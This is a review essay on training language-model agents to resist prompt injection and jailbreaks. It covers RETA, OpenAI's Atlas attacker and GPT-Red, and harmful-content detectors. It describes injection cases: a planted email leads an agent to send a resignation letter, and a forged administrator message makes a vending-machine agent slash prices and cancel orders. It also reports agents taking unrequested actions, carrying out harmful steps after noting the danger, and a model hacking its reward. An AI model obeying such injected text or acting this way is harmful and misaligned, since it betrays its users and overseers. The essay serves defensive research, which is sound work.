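Compatible injections remain a problem for any defence that only checks whether two instructions conflict. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RETA, a method that applies a stricter test, requiring the agent's next action to follow from the user's task alone. If the user asked only for a summary, emailing it to a stranger fails this test, even though sending the email is compatible with writing the summary. The test also gives the defender a fixed reference, because an attacker can keep rewording an injection but cannot change what the user asked for.

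After reading a tool's output, the defender writes out its reasoning before it acts. In that reasoning, it should identify anything in the output meant to redirect the agent and justify the planned tool calls based on the user's task, without relying on instructions in the output.

The training attacks come from an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning against a frozen, undefended copy of the target model. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues rewarded such an attacker only for success. Its attacks clustered around two templates, and a defender trained on them became more vulnerable to one unfamiliar family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent.

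They therefore added a reward for novelty. A language model summarises the strategy behind each injection, and an algorithm maintains a dictionary of 32 basic strategies that combine to describe the ones found so far. A judge then rates from 1 to 5 how well the dictionary explains the new injection, and the novelty reward is

$$r_{\text{div}}=1-\frac{\text{rating}-1}{4}$$

A familiar strategy rated 5 earns no reward, and one rated 2 earns 0.75. Every 50 steps, the dictionary incorporates the successful strategies that it had explained poorly, so repeating them no longer earns a reward. The direct evidence for this novelty reward is suggestive at best. Over five phases of training with it, the success rate of an unfamiliar attack on the resulting defenders fell from 50 to 20 per cent. Without it, the rate rose from 20 to 25 per cent, so the two runs ended only five points apart.

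The defender then trains on the successful attacks with three rewards. It earns 1 if the agent does not carry out the injected task and 1 if it completes the user's task, and programs check both. A judge scores the reasoning, but this score carries less weight. The training algorithm, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them up. For example, one of four runs might resist the injection and complete the user's task, two might resist but abandon the task, and one might complete the task but also obey the attacker. The two checked rewards add up to 2, 1, 1 and 1, so GRPO would treat the last three runs alike. GDPO penalises the rarer failure more, giving −0.73 to the run that obeyed the attacker and −0.42 to each of the two that abandoned the task, before a final rescaling.

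He et al. trained their model on shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks in messaging, banking, office work and travel. They ran six attacks that adapt to each defence. TAP, Strategy and Genetic Search revise prompts, while AutoInject, RL-Hammer and PISmith train an attacker model for each case. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the attack succeeded. MetaSecAlign, the strongest competing defence, fine-tunes a model to ignore instructions in tool outputs.

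| Attack | Qwen3-4B, undefended | MetaSecAlign | RETA | Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | MetaSecAlign | RETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 25.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 20.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Strategy | 32.5 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Genetic Search | 57.5 | 25.0 | 7.5 | 35.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| AutoInject | 35.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| RL-Hammer | 17.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| PISmith | 25.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
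| Average | 32.1 | 12.5 | 2.9 | 14.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

Each figure comes from 40 cases, so a single case changes it by 2.5 percentage points. For Qwen, the six attacks together succeeded 7 times in 240 against RETA and 30 times against MetaSecAlign, a convincing difference. For Llama, the counts of 9 and 12 are too close to be convincing. The cases were hard, chosen because the undefended model had already failed on them. However, the attackers had a limited number of tries. Genetic Search had 200 per case, and RL-Hammer and PISmith had only 80 in which to train an attacker.

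On Qwen, RETA made the model more resistant but somewhat less useful. Under adaptive attack, it completed the user's task in 55.8 per cent of cases, the lowest rate of all the defences tested, compared with 57.5 for the undefended model and 69.2 for MetaSecAlign. On Llama it had the highest rate, 49.2 per cent, against 47.9 for MetaSecAlign. Without an attack, RETA completed 60.8 per cent of tasks on Qwen and 45.4 on Llama, compared with 61.9 and 48.5 for the undefended models. On office tasks, the reasoning also lengthened the average Qwen run from 4.4 to 11.3 seconds and nearly doubled the number of tokens used.

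In a comparison on Qwen, the Genetic Search attack still succeeded 50 per cent of the time after reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. Using the trained attacker's injections cut this to 17.5 per cent, and the full method, with reasoning and separate rewards, cut it to 7.5 per cent. The last step introduced both changes at once, so their individual contributions are unknown.

When RETA failed to finish the user's task, it had often rejected information the task required, such as a detail the user had told it to look up, because the information came from an untrusted source. In some of the successful attacks, the defender wrote that the injected instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. The rewards score the finished run and the quality of the reasoning, but they don't check whether each action follows from the reasoning before it. He and colleagues propose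 adding a reward for that at every step.

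## Attack models at production scale: GPT-Red and deployed systems

He and colleagues trained RETA's attacker against small models on a few kinds of task. By December 2025, OpenAI was using a trained attacker on a public product, ChatGPT Atlas. Atlas is a web browser with an agent mode, in which a model looks at pages, clicks and types for the user, often while logged in to the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the attacker works and how the attacks it found led to a new version of the agent.

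### An attacker for a browser agent

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, mistakes its text for an instruction, and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

Most earlier automated attackers looked for simpler failures, such as making a model print a given string or call one tool by mistake. The Atlas attacker is trained to cause an outcome that may take tens or even hundreds of steps, and it gets feedback only at the end. There is no practical way to compute a gradient through the browser and mail server that connect the wording of an email to a message in someone else's inbox. Reinforcement learning doesn't need that gradient, because it uses a single score at the end of the run to adjust the probability of every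 token in the attack.

Attacks with such distant goals rarely succeed at first. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent goes along with an attack at each of 30 steps with probability 0.9. The whole attack then works 4 per cent of the time, and about 70 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so they would provide no learning signal for GRPO.

OpenAI reduces this problem by letting the attacker test drafts while it is still reasoning. The attacker sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The record shows where the agent resisted, so the attacker can revise that part and try again before submitting a final version. If these revisions raised the probability of success at each step to 0.98, the attack would work 55 per cent of the time. Outsiders can't test their drafts this well, because OpenAI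 hides the agent's full reasoning from users. OpenAI hopes to find vulnerabilities before outsiders do, and it reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports.

When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent against it, prioritizing attacks that currently work. By the time of the announcement, it had released one such version to all Atlas users. The records also reveal possible repairs outside the model, such as in monitoring or the safety instructions that accompany each task. If staff see a new technique in the wild, they can imitate it and put it through the same loop.

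OpenAI published no attack success rate for the agent before or after the update, so the announcement shows that the method was in use but not how well it worked. The company wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that the risk is severe because injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". OpenAI advised users to give the agent narrow tasks, read its requests for confirmation and keep it logged out where they can. Staying logged out does not prevent an attack, but it limits the damage if one succeeds.

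### Ordinary tasks with a slot for the attacker

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends the approach from one browser to most of what the company's agents do. Wallace and colleagues built most of its training environments from tasks that OpenAI already used to teach its models useful skills, such as searching the web, reading email and calendars, calling outside programs and writing code. They added a place in each task where the attacker can insert its own content. The number of attack environments therefore grows with the number of ordinary tasks, and the defender always has a real task to complete.

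GPT-Red may change only a deliberately small slot, which is either a single tool response, such as one search result or the body of one email, or a few unprivileged files, such as a downloaded market report. It may not change privileged files, such as a user's standing instructions for a coding agent, or alter how a tool works. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original contents of the slot. In some environments it has to submit a picture, which it makes with an image generator. A picture that replaces a document must still show the facts that the user's task requires.

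Without these limits, the attacker would find attacks that no outsider could carry out. For example, a defender trained on messages forged to look like they came from its user might learn to distrust its user, which would make it a worse assistant without making it safer on the web.

### One round of the game

At the start of each round, the training program draws a task, a defender and a malicious goal, such as deleting a directory or sending a simulated password to an outside server. GPT-Red drafts an attack and calls a tool that puts it in the slot, runs the defender from that point and returns the result. GPT-Red can then revise the draft and call the tool again, or write a short program that tries many variants at once. In one published run, it narrowed down a secret PIN over successive queries.

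The tool's report often includes the probabilities that the defender assigned to its tokens, which GPT-Red can use to tell how close a failed attack came to succeeding. If a revision raises the probability of the wanted action from one in a million to one in a thousand, the attack will still fail almost every time, but GPT-Red can detect the improvement.

When GPT-Red stops testing or runs out of time, it submits one attack, and the training program discards the trial runs. Code and judge models then check that the attack stays within the limits. For example, a forged tool response must have the format and length of a real one. GPT-Red receives no reward for an invalid attack, even if it would have worked. If the attack is valid, the defender resumes its task with the attack in place, and each side receives its own reward.

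For indirect injections, GPT-Red is rewarded if the malicious goal is achieved, and the defender is rewarded only if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. If the defender stops work at the first suspicious sentence, neither side is rewarded. GPT-Red also can't win by making the defender produce gibberish, a strategy that Paulus and colleagues criticized zero-sum games for rewarding. The direct injections build on IH-Challenge and are closer to zero-sum, because code checks whether the defender broke a higher-priority rule and one side's gain is usually the other's loss.

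For jailbreaks, a judge uses a rubric to score how close the response comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red tries to raise this score, while the defender tries to lower it. Two filters rule out easy wins. An attack must not already contain the forbidden content and merely ask for a translation, since the response would tell the user nothing new. It must also resemble a conversation a real user might have.

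Even when code did the grading, trained attackers found cases where the code departed from the intended rule. In one example, the system message bans Unicode symbols and the user asks for an answer in Chinese. The grader counts the Chinese characters as a violation, though the rule's author can hardly have meant that. OpenAI revised the grading to remove such ambiguities for its later tests of GPT-5.6, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

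### Why one defender is not enough

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. That strategy works poorly against a population of defenders. If an attack works 90 per cent of the time on one of nine defenders and never on the other eight, an attacker that always uses it wins only 10 per cent of its games. To do better, it has to use the querying tool to find out which attacks work on each defender.

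Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed each successful attack on the eight defenders it had not targeted. The attacks did not always work on the other defenders, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to their targets.

They also checked whether the attacker and defender would cycle through the same strategies, each forgetting old tricks as it learned new ones. In a smaller self-play run on IH-Challenge tasks, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist the current trick and recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones at breaking nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker at least was not forgetting. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others, and its attacks were more repetitive.

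For the full run, GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5 itself. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary training to keep GPT-Red honest and good at following instructions.

### Frozen, querying and self-play attackers

Training an attacker costs much more than prompting a frozen model to write attacks. To compare the two approaches, Wallace and colleagues trained small GPT-5-series defenders against three attackers: a frozen one, a frozen one that could query the defender and revise its attacks, and one that learned by self-play. The defenders trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

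This agrees with what Paulus and colleagues found for an untrained attacker. It does not necessarily contradict Wen and colleagues' result, because their frozen attacker had already learned to attack, while OpenAI's attacker had only instructions.

The test may also have favoured self-play. It averaged the defenders' resistance over direct-injection benchmarks, and four of the six that OpenAI lists consist of attacks written by trained attackers in other runs. A defender trained against such an attacker has probably encountered similar attacks. The comparison therefore supports self-play as a defence against the kind of attacks that self-play produces, but is weaker evidence about attacks written by people.

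### How strong GPT-Red is

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios outside its training, copied from a public competition in late 2025 in which people wrote indirect injections for agents. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13 per cent, according to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red.

Part of that gap comes from being able to query the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it could submit only a single attack. It did much better once it could query the defender and revise its attack, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. The defender, GPT-5.1, was also easy to attack by the standards of mid-2026, since it had never trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker.

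GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, built by the company Andon Labs, talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then posed as a trusted administrator in a message to the live agent. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents as well, and cancelled another customer's order. The test covered a single system, but GPT-Red had only a description and a simulation to work from, which a well-informed criminal might also have.

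In another exercise, GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's training each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten tasks. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. The training therefore seems to matter most where the obvious attacks fail.

### How GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red

After GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections and included them, along with ordinary tasks, in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 had not taken part in GPT-Red's self-play, and GPT-Red was no longer learning, so it could not learn new attacks from weaknesses specific to GPT-5.6.

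We can therefore conclude little about GPT-5.6 from the theorems about self-play. They apply to a defender whose opponent would switch to any prompt that worked, but GPT-5.6 faced an opponent that had stopped improving. Attacker and defender adapt to each other mainly from one release to the next, as OpenAI trains a stronger attacker against its latest models and uses it on their successor.

This arrangement has a practical advantage over Self-RedTeam's single model. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company, and the model it releases was never trained to write attacks as part of the game.

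Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each worked over repeated trials. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out whole datasets and all of agentic coding. The model's resistance on these held-out sets ranged from just over 50 to 89 per cent.

OpenAI had been training models against weaker precursors of GPT-Red for about six months before GPT-5.6, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. GPT-5.1 is therefore the last release that certainly had no such training, which makes it the natural one to compare with GPT-5.6. But much else changed between the two, and the paper does not include a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The improvement on some tests is too large for the attacks to be irrelevant, but the results do not show how much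 of it the attacks caused.

### What each percentage counts

GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, named Sol, Terra and Luna from the most capable to the cheapest. The main results differ in who wrote the attacks and in what their percentages measure.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Counted over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red, querying Sol | Attempts | 0.05% succeeded |
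| Indirect injections in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red, querying GPT-5.6 | Attempts | Under 4% succeeded |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | An earlier trained attacker, stored | Stored attacks | 95.9% resisted (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| The competition's original attacks | People, stored | Stored attacks | 100% resisted, after correction of one grading error |

The second row is not directly comparable with GPT-Red's 84 per cent success rate against GPT-5.1. The 84 per cent is a share of scenarios, while the second row gives the success rate per attempt, which OpenAI defines as successful attacks divided by queries to the defender. For Sol, that rate was 3.77 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed in 32 per cent of scenarios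 at that rate. But GPT-Red's attempts build on one another and some scenarios are harder than others, so the true figure could be well above or below that.

The same caution applies to the 0.05 per cent rate for direct injections, or one attempt in 2,000, though that is still very low against an opponent that can watch the defender and revise its attacks.

The rate for indirect injections is about 75 times higher. Terra and Luna did slightly better than Sol on these, at 3.32 and 2.94 per cent, so the most capable model was the easiest to hijack. OpenAI ran the indirect test on the model without its surrounding safeguards, and expects real attackers to succeed less often.

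GPT-Red was the attacker in the first two tests, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. These tests show that the training worked against the attacker it was designed for. The third test replays attacks from an attacker that specialised in text resembling a model's private reasoning, which the defender then mistakes for its own. The score rose from 5.2 to 95.9 per cent, so GPT-5.6 has largely learned to resist these attacks. The starting score was low partly because the attacker had been trained to produce attacks that worked on the models available at the time. The attacks were also fixed, so the test does not show how well GPT-5.6 resists attacks adapted to it.

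One advantage of the competition's attacks is that people wrote them. GPT-5.6 resisted every one, but the attacks date from 2025, and a fixed list can't be used to measure further improvement once a model resists everything on it.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed no comparable gain against jailbreaks. In OpenAI's test with attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation, it did about as well as GPT-5.5, again without the production safeguards. The model improved most on the attacks it had practised most, and Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and on attacks over several turns.

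OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal and general ability. It reports that normal capabilities were unaffected, and takes this as a sign that the model learned to resist malicious instructions rather than refuse legitimate requests, but it published no figures. The claim is plausible because the self-play game rewards a defender for finishing its task. Figures would still be useful, because OpenAI's announcement of IH-Challenge also claimed no regressions, although numbers in the same announcement showed a modest loss in conversation.

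An agent that resists instructions from third parties can also still overstep its user's instructions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to exceed the user's intent in coding tasks, for example by taking actions nobody had requested, though it rarely did so.

### Newer system cards

A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model. In its cards, OpenAI used to measure robustness to prompt injection with fixed sets of known attacks. On attacks through search and function calls, the robustness score rose from 0.42 for GPT-5.1 to 0.57 for GPT-5.2, 0.70 for GPT-5.4 and 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On attacks through connectors, which link a model to services such as email, the score had reached 1.00 by GPT-5.5.

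OpenAI dropped both sets from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) because recent models had nearly mastered them, and it now relies on GPT-Red for its internal tests. Astra's training continued the GPT-Red approach of reinforcing resistance to an automated attacker while preserving the ability to finish legitimate tasks. On indirect injections, the defender's success rate per query rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, reducing failures by a factor of 18. On direct injections, Astra scored 99.99 per cent, and OpenAI considers that test saturated too.

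Astra did less well in a test by the security company Gray Swan, which had no part in the training. Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions of early 2026. These attacks use hidden instructions intended to make coding, tool-using and computer-using agents steal or destroy data or move money. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5 per cent against Astra and 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's safeguards were switched on, but OpenAI does not state whether Sol's were, so the training may account for only part of the difference.

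Astra's jailbreak results are for the model alone, without the classifiers normally used with it. One test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cyberattacks, written by attacker models including GPT-Red. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that supplied no training data, which makes the test fairer than most. Another test lets attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models in both tests, whereas GPT-5.6 had not improved on the adaptive one.

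The same card reports another injection test, which OpenAI classifies as communication between agents. An agent with a browsing task and no internet connection finds a simulated message board, where posts that appear to come from other agents urge it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions 52 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's rate does not estimate how often it would happen in normal use. Still, Sol had resisted over 96 per cent of GPT-Red's indirect injections, so its resistance evidently depended on the form in which injected instructions arrived.

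The newest models do not continue the trend on every measure. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the smaller GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 per cent on direct injections but 97.13 per cent on indirect ones. If the tests are the same as Astra's, that puts it closer to GPT-5.6 Sol than to Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's statement that both GPT-6.2 models, which followed in November, had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and that the company responded by adjusting when they refuse high-risk requests. By his account, this only partly made up for the loss. Robustness does not automatically carry over from one model to the next, so developers have to train and test for it again.

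Other developers also use reinforcement learning this way. Wallace and colleagues cite the system card of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of rewarding a model for resisting malicious inputs. The inputs in that kind of training come from human testers, prompted models or real attacks rather than from a large trained attacker. Wallace and colleagues place a 2025 paper on defending Google's Gemini against indirect injections among earlier work that prompted models to attack or trained attackers on narrow goals.

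Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. In Anthropic's own tests of attacks on agents, however, the model was broadly comparable to its predecessors, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. That result can be compared with Astra's 8.5 per cent only if the attacks, the number of attempts and the safeguards were the same.

An informal test of another Claude model gives some idea of how well such training works outside the laboratory. Willison describes a challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it leak a secret. The assistant's instructions told it never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent draws from one kind of attack, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in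 2,000. Willison, who has followed prompt injection for years, concludes that the labs' training has made these attacks much harder. He still would not recommend a production system in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

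## Better answers versus better detection

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page contains a hidden instruction to email the user's files to a stranger. If the training described so far has worked, the assistant writes the summary and sends no email. The user loses nothing, but the operator gets no alert or record of the attack, so it can't block the page, warn other users or count how often this happens. A detector that reads the same page gives the operator a label, the score behind it and a log entry. But it doesn't make the assistant more resistant to attacks, so if the detector misses the page, a vulnerable assistant still sends the email.

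More exactly, training the policy $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ makes good responses more likely. A detector computes a score $s_\phi(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm when

$$s_\phi(x,y)\ \ge\ \tau$$

Some detectors read only the prompt $x$. Training adjusts $\phi$ so that a detector's alarms match the true labels, and the operator chooses the threshold $\tau$. A policy receives full reward for ignoring an injection, even one it did not detect, whereas a detector receives full reward for flagging an attack, even if the attack would have failed anyway.

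A detector's threshold is a practical advantage because developers can change it within minutes. A bank can set it low and put up with many alarms, while a site for crime novelists can set it high. To make the policy itself refuse more or less readily, developers usually have to rewrite its instructions or train it again.

An operator can count refusals as a rough way to detect attacks. But the count leaves out both the injections that succeed and the ones the policy handles best, by ignoring them and finishing the user's task.

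### Recognising harm and acting on it

Several studies from 2026 tested whether a model that recognises attacks also resists them. Each study had the same model judge a task and carry it out.

*SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks whose harm becomes apparent only when the agent combines facts from different screens. Each harmful task has a benign counterpart. When shown the pages and asked for a verdict, agents that reason before answering detected harm fairly well, choosing to stop on 90 to 97 per cent of the harmful tasks and 9 to 15 per cent of the benign ones. Yet when the same agents carried out the tasks, they confirmed harmful actions, often after noting the danger in their reasoning.

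An agent's ability to recognise harm depends partly on where the decisive fact appears and whether the agent is asked for a verdict. When asked at the moment of confirming, agents chose to stop on 29 to 45 per cent of harmful tasks if the fact was on the current page, but on only 2 to 14 per cent if they had read it several screens earlier in an email.

*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) reports the same gap in agents that operate phones. The comparison uses 144 misuse tasks and the same tasks reworded as questions about whether they are harmful. In two of the agents, neurons associated with safety were much less active when the model had to carry out a task than when it had to judge one.

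Chat models show the gap too, but its size varies widely by subject. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), open-weight models correctly identified a harm and still gave guidance on it in 4 per cent of cases about trafficking, 39 per cent about labour, 53 per cent about scientific fraud and 79 per cent about surveillance. The surveillance figure may reflect what developers taught the models to refuse more than any failure to use what they know, since some surveillance, such as monitoring employees, is legal in many places.

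Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the cause in the weights. They collected harmful responses from jailbroken Llama and Qwen models and gave each weight $W$ the score

$$I(W)=W\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

where $L$ is the loss on those responses. The score estimates how far the loss would fall if the weight became zero. A strongly negative score means that the loss would rise, so the weight supports harmful responses. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, sparing any that ordinary tasks also need. They removed only about one weight in 100,000 to 200,000, yet the models produced far less harmful content under jailbreaks. The models could still refuse harmful requests, recognise them and explain what was wrong with them. Removing the weights behind refusal had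 the reverse effect, leaving the ability to produce harmful content intact.

The altered models tended to refuse even when asked only to classify or explain a request, so the researchers had to write the start of the answer for them. Still, the results are good evidence that a model can lose one skill and keep the other. They are weaker evidence about training, because reinforcement learning changes many weights at once and is not confined to one group of them.

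*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a multilingual model's activations. Harmfulness can be read from the middle layers, while the largest changes that accompany a refusal occur in the late layers. The directions for harmfulness and refusal are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of at most 0.10.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) casts doubt on a remedy these findings suggest, which is to read the judgement of harm directly from the model's activations and raise an alarm when the model complies anyway. At the same false alarm rate, such monitors did no better than watching whether the model refused. One of them, Latent Guard, flagged between 45 and 218 harmful prompts per model that the model had apparently answered. But of the twelve answers the researchers read, two were refusals in unusual words, about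 half were hedged or sanitised, and only three or four complied outright. Between 366 and 568 harmful requests phrased as persuasion got past the model, Latent Guard and the separate detector Llama Guard 3.

So a system can have one skill without the other, but a well-disguised attack often defeats both. If a policy complies with 10 per cent of attacks and a detector misses 10 per cent, an operator therefore can't assume that only 1 per cent will get past both.

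### Rewarding correct labels

A detector's reward is easy to define when the training examples are already labelled. In *GuardReasoner-VL*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a detector for text and images that reasons about a prompt and a response before classifying each as harmful or not. They began with supervised training on 123,000 examples, with reasoning written by GPT-4o. They then ran the model four times on each example and kept those it always got wrong. They made some of these harder by joining two examples and labelling the result harmful if either part was, which trains the detector to find harmful material buried in harmless material.

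GRPO then trains the model on about 12,000 of these hard examples. The basic reward is

$$r_s=f\times(0.5\,p+0.5\,q)$$

where $f$ is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise, $p$ is 1 if the prompt's label is correct, and $q$ is 1 if the response's label is correct. One correct label out of two earns 0.5. The full reward also takes account of the length $\ell$ of the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1:

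$$r=\frac{r_s-1}{\min(\ell,\beta)^2}$$

Two correct labels earn 0, the maximum, at any length. With $\beta=1$, one correct label earns −2 if the reasoning is half the maximum length and −0.5 if it is the full length, so the penalty for a mistake shrinks as the reasoning gets longer. This also helps on hard examples, where all 16 responses in a group may be wrong and the basic reward would then provide no training signal. The length term still distinguishes between responses of different lengths, but in that case it can only train the model to reason for longer. A version with $\beta=1/6$ stops rewarding extra length beyond a sixth of the maximum. It used about 14 per cent fewer tokens and scored about one point lower.

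The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks that raise an alarm). The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 79.1 per cent on prompts and 77.6 on responses. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a detector trained only by supervised fine-tuning, scored 48.0 and 54.0. Images account for much of the difference on prompts, because Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.5 per cent on prompts that consist of an image alone. On text prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.9 and Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 67.2.

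F1 also does not show the rate of false alarms. On a test where half the prompts are harmful, a detector with 79 per cent precision and 79 per cent recall has an F1 of 79 and flags 21 per cent of harmless prompts. A detector with 99 per cent precision and 66 per cent recall has the same F1 but flags only 0.7 per cent.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, report results for harmless and harmful prompts separately. Their detector, GuardAdvisor, gives a label and a short explanation. Supervised training made it over-cautious, and more examples made this worse, so the researchers added a GRPO stage on separate data. A judge gives a reward of 1 only if the output contains exactly one label, the label is correct, and the explanation fits both the label and a reference explanation. The model could hack an earlier reward based on shared keywords by labelling a prompt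 harmful while arguing that it was harmless.

The choice of data for GRPO mattered as much as the reward. When the harmless examples resembled those from the supervised stage, the training reward became nearly perfect but accuracy on new harmless prompts fell. The table shows the percentage of prompts that GuardAdvisor handled correctly as the researchers introduced unfamiliar harmless datasets.

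| Training | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.0 | 97.8 |
| Then GRPO, one unfamiliar dataset | 75.2 | 96.0 |
| Then GRPO, seven unfamiliar datasets | 87.5 | 84.3 |
| The same, with balanced categories | 95.1 | 86.0 |

Most of the change down to the third row came from the detector raising fewer false alarms but missing more attacks, which an operator can also achieve by moving a threshold. In the last step, the detector got more of both the harmless and the harmful prompts right, which moving a threshold cannot do. Over the whole process, errors on harmless prompts fell from 31 to 5 per cent, while errors on harmful ones rose from 2 to 14 per cent. (A correct label with an unsuitable explanation counts as an error, so the rates of false alarms and misses may be slightly lower.) WildGuard, which gives no explanation, got 91.7 per cent of harmless prompts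 and 89.1 per cent of harmful ones right, about the same on average as the detector. Llama Guard 3 got only 57.1 per cent of the harmless prompts right.

Reinforcement learning can also train the detector's opponent and leave the detector to supervised learning. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, did this for DuoGuard, a small detector for English, French, German and Spanish. A generator $G$ takes a labelled example and writes a new one, in a chosen language, that should deserve the same label $c$. A classifier $C$ then estimates the label. The game is

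$$\min_{C}\ \max_{G}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim G}\big[-\log p_C(c\mid\tilde x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,G_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The generator's reward is 0.11 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when that probability is 0.1. In practice, DPO trains the generator to prefer examples the classifier got wrong over those it got right. The researchers then add the misclassified examples to the training data and retrain the classifier from scratch. *MrGuard* (2025), by contrast, uses GRPO to train the detector itself, which is multilingual.

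Deng and colleagues prove that their game converges to an equilibrium for a suitable $\beta$. The proof assumes that each player can choose any probability distribution, which a classifier with half a billion parameters can't do. It also assumes that the label each new example inherits is correct. A generator trained to fool the classifier can succeed by turning a harmful request into a harmless one, and the classifier would then learn to flag harmless requests. Self-RedTeam and CHASE added terms to the attacker's reward to discourage this. DuoGuard relies on separate instructions for safe and unsafe examples and on filtering.

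DuoGuard averaged an F1 of 74.9 per cent on six English benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for Llama Guard 3, which has 16 times as many parameters. Much of that lead comes from one benchmark, RTP-LX, where DuoGuard scored 91.7 and Llama Guard 3 scored 48.5. Without it, the lead shrinks from 11.5 points to about 5. On XSTest, where harmless requests resemble harmful ones, DuoGuard scored 82.3 and Llama Guard 3 scored 88.4. The generated data mainly helped in the other three languages, since 81 per cent of the original data was in English.

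### False alarms when attacks are rare

Benchmarks contain far more attacks than ordinary traffic does. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless prompts. A million prompts then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless prompts. The detector catches 95 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94 per cent. In general, if a share $a$ of prompts are attacks, recall is $R$ and the false-alarm rate is $F$,

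$$\text{precision}=\frac{aR}{aR+(1-a)F}$$

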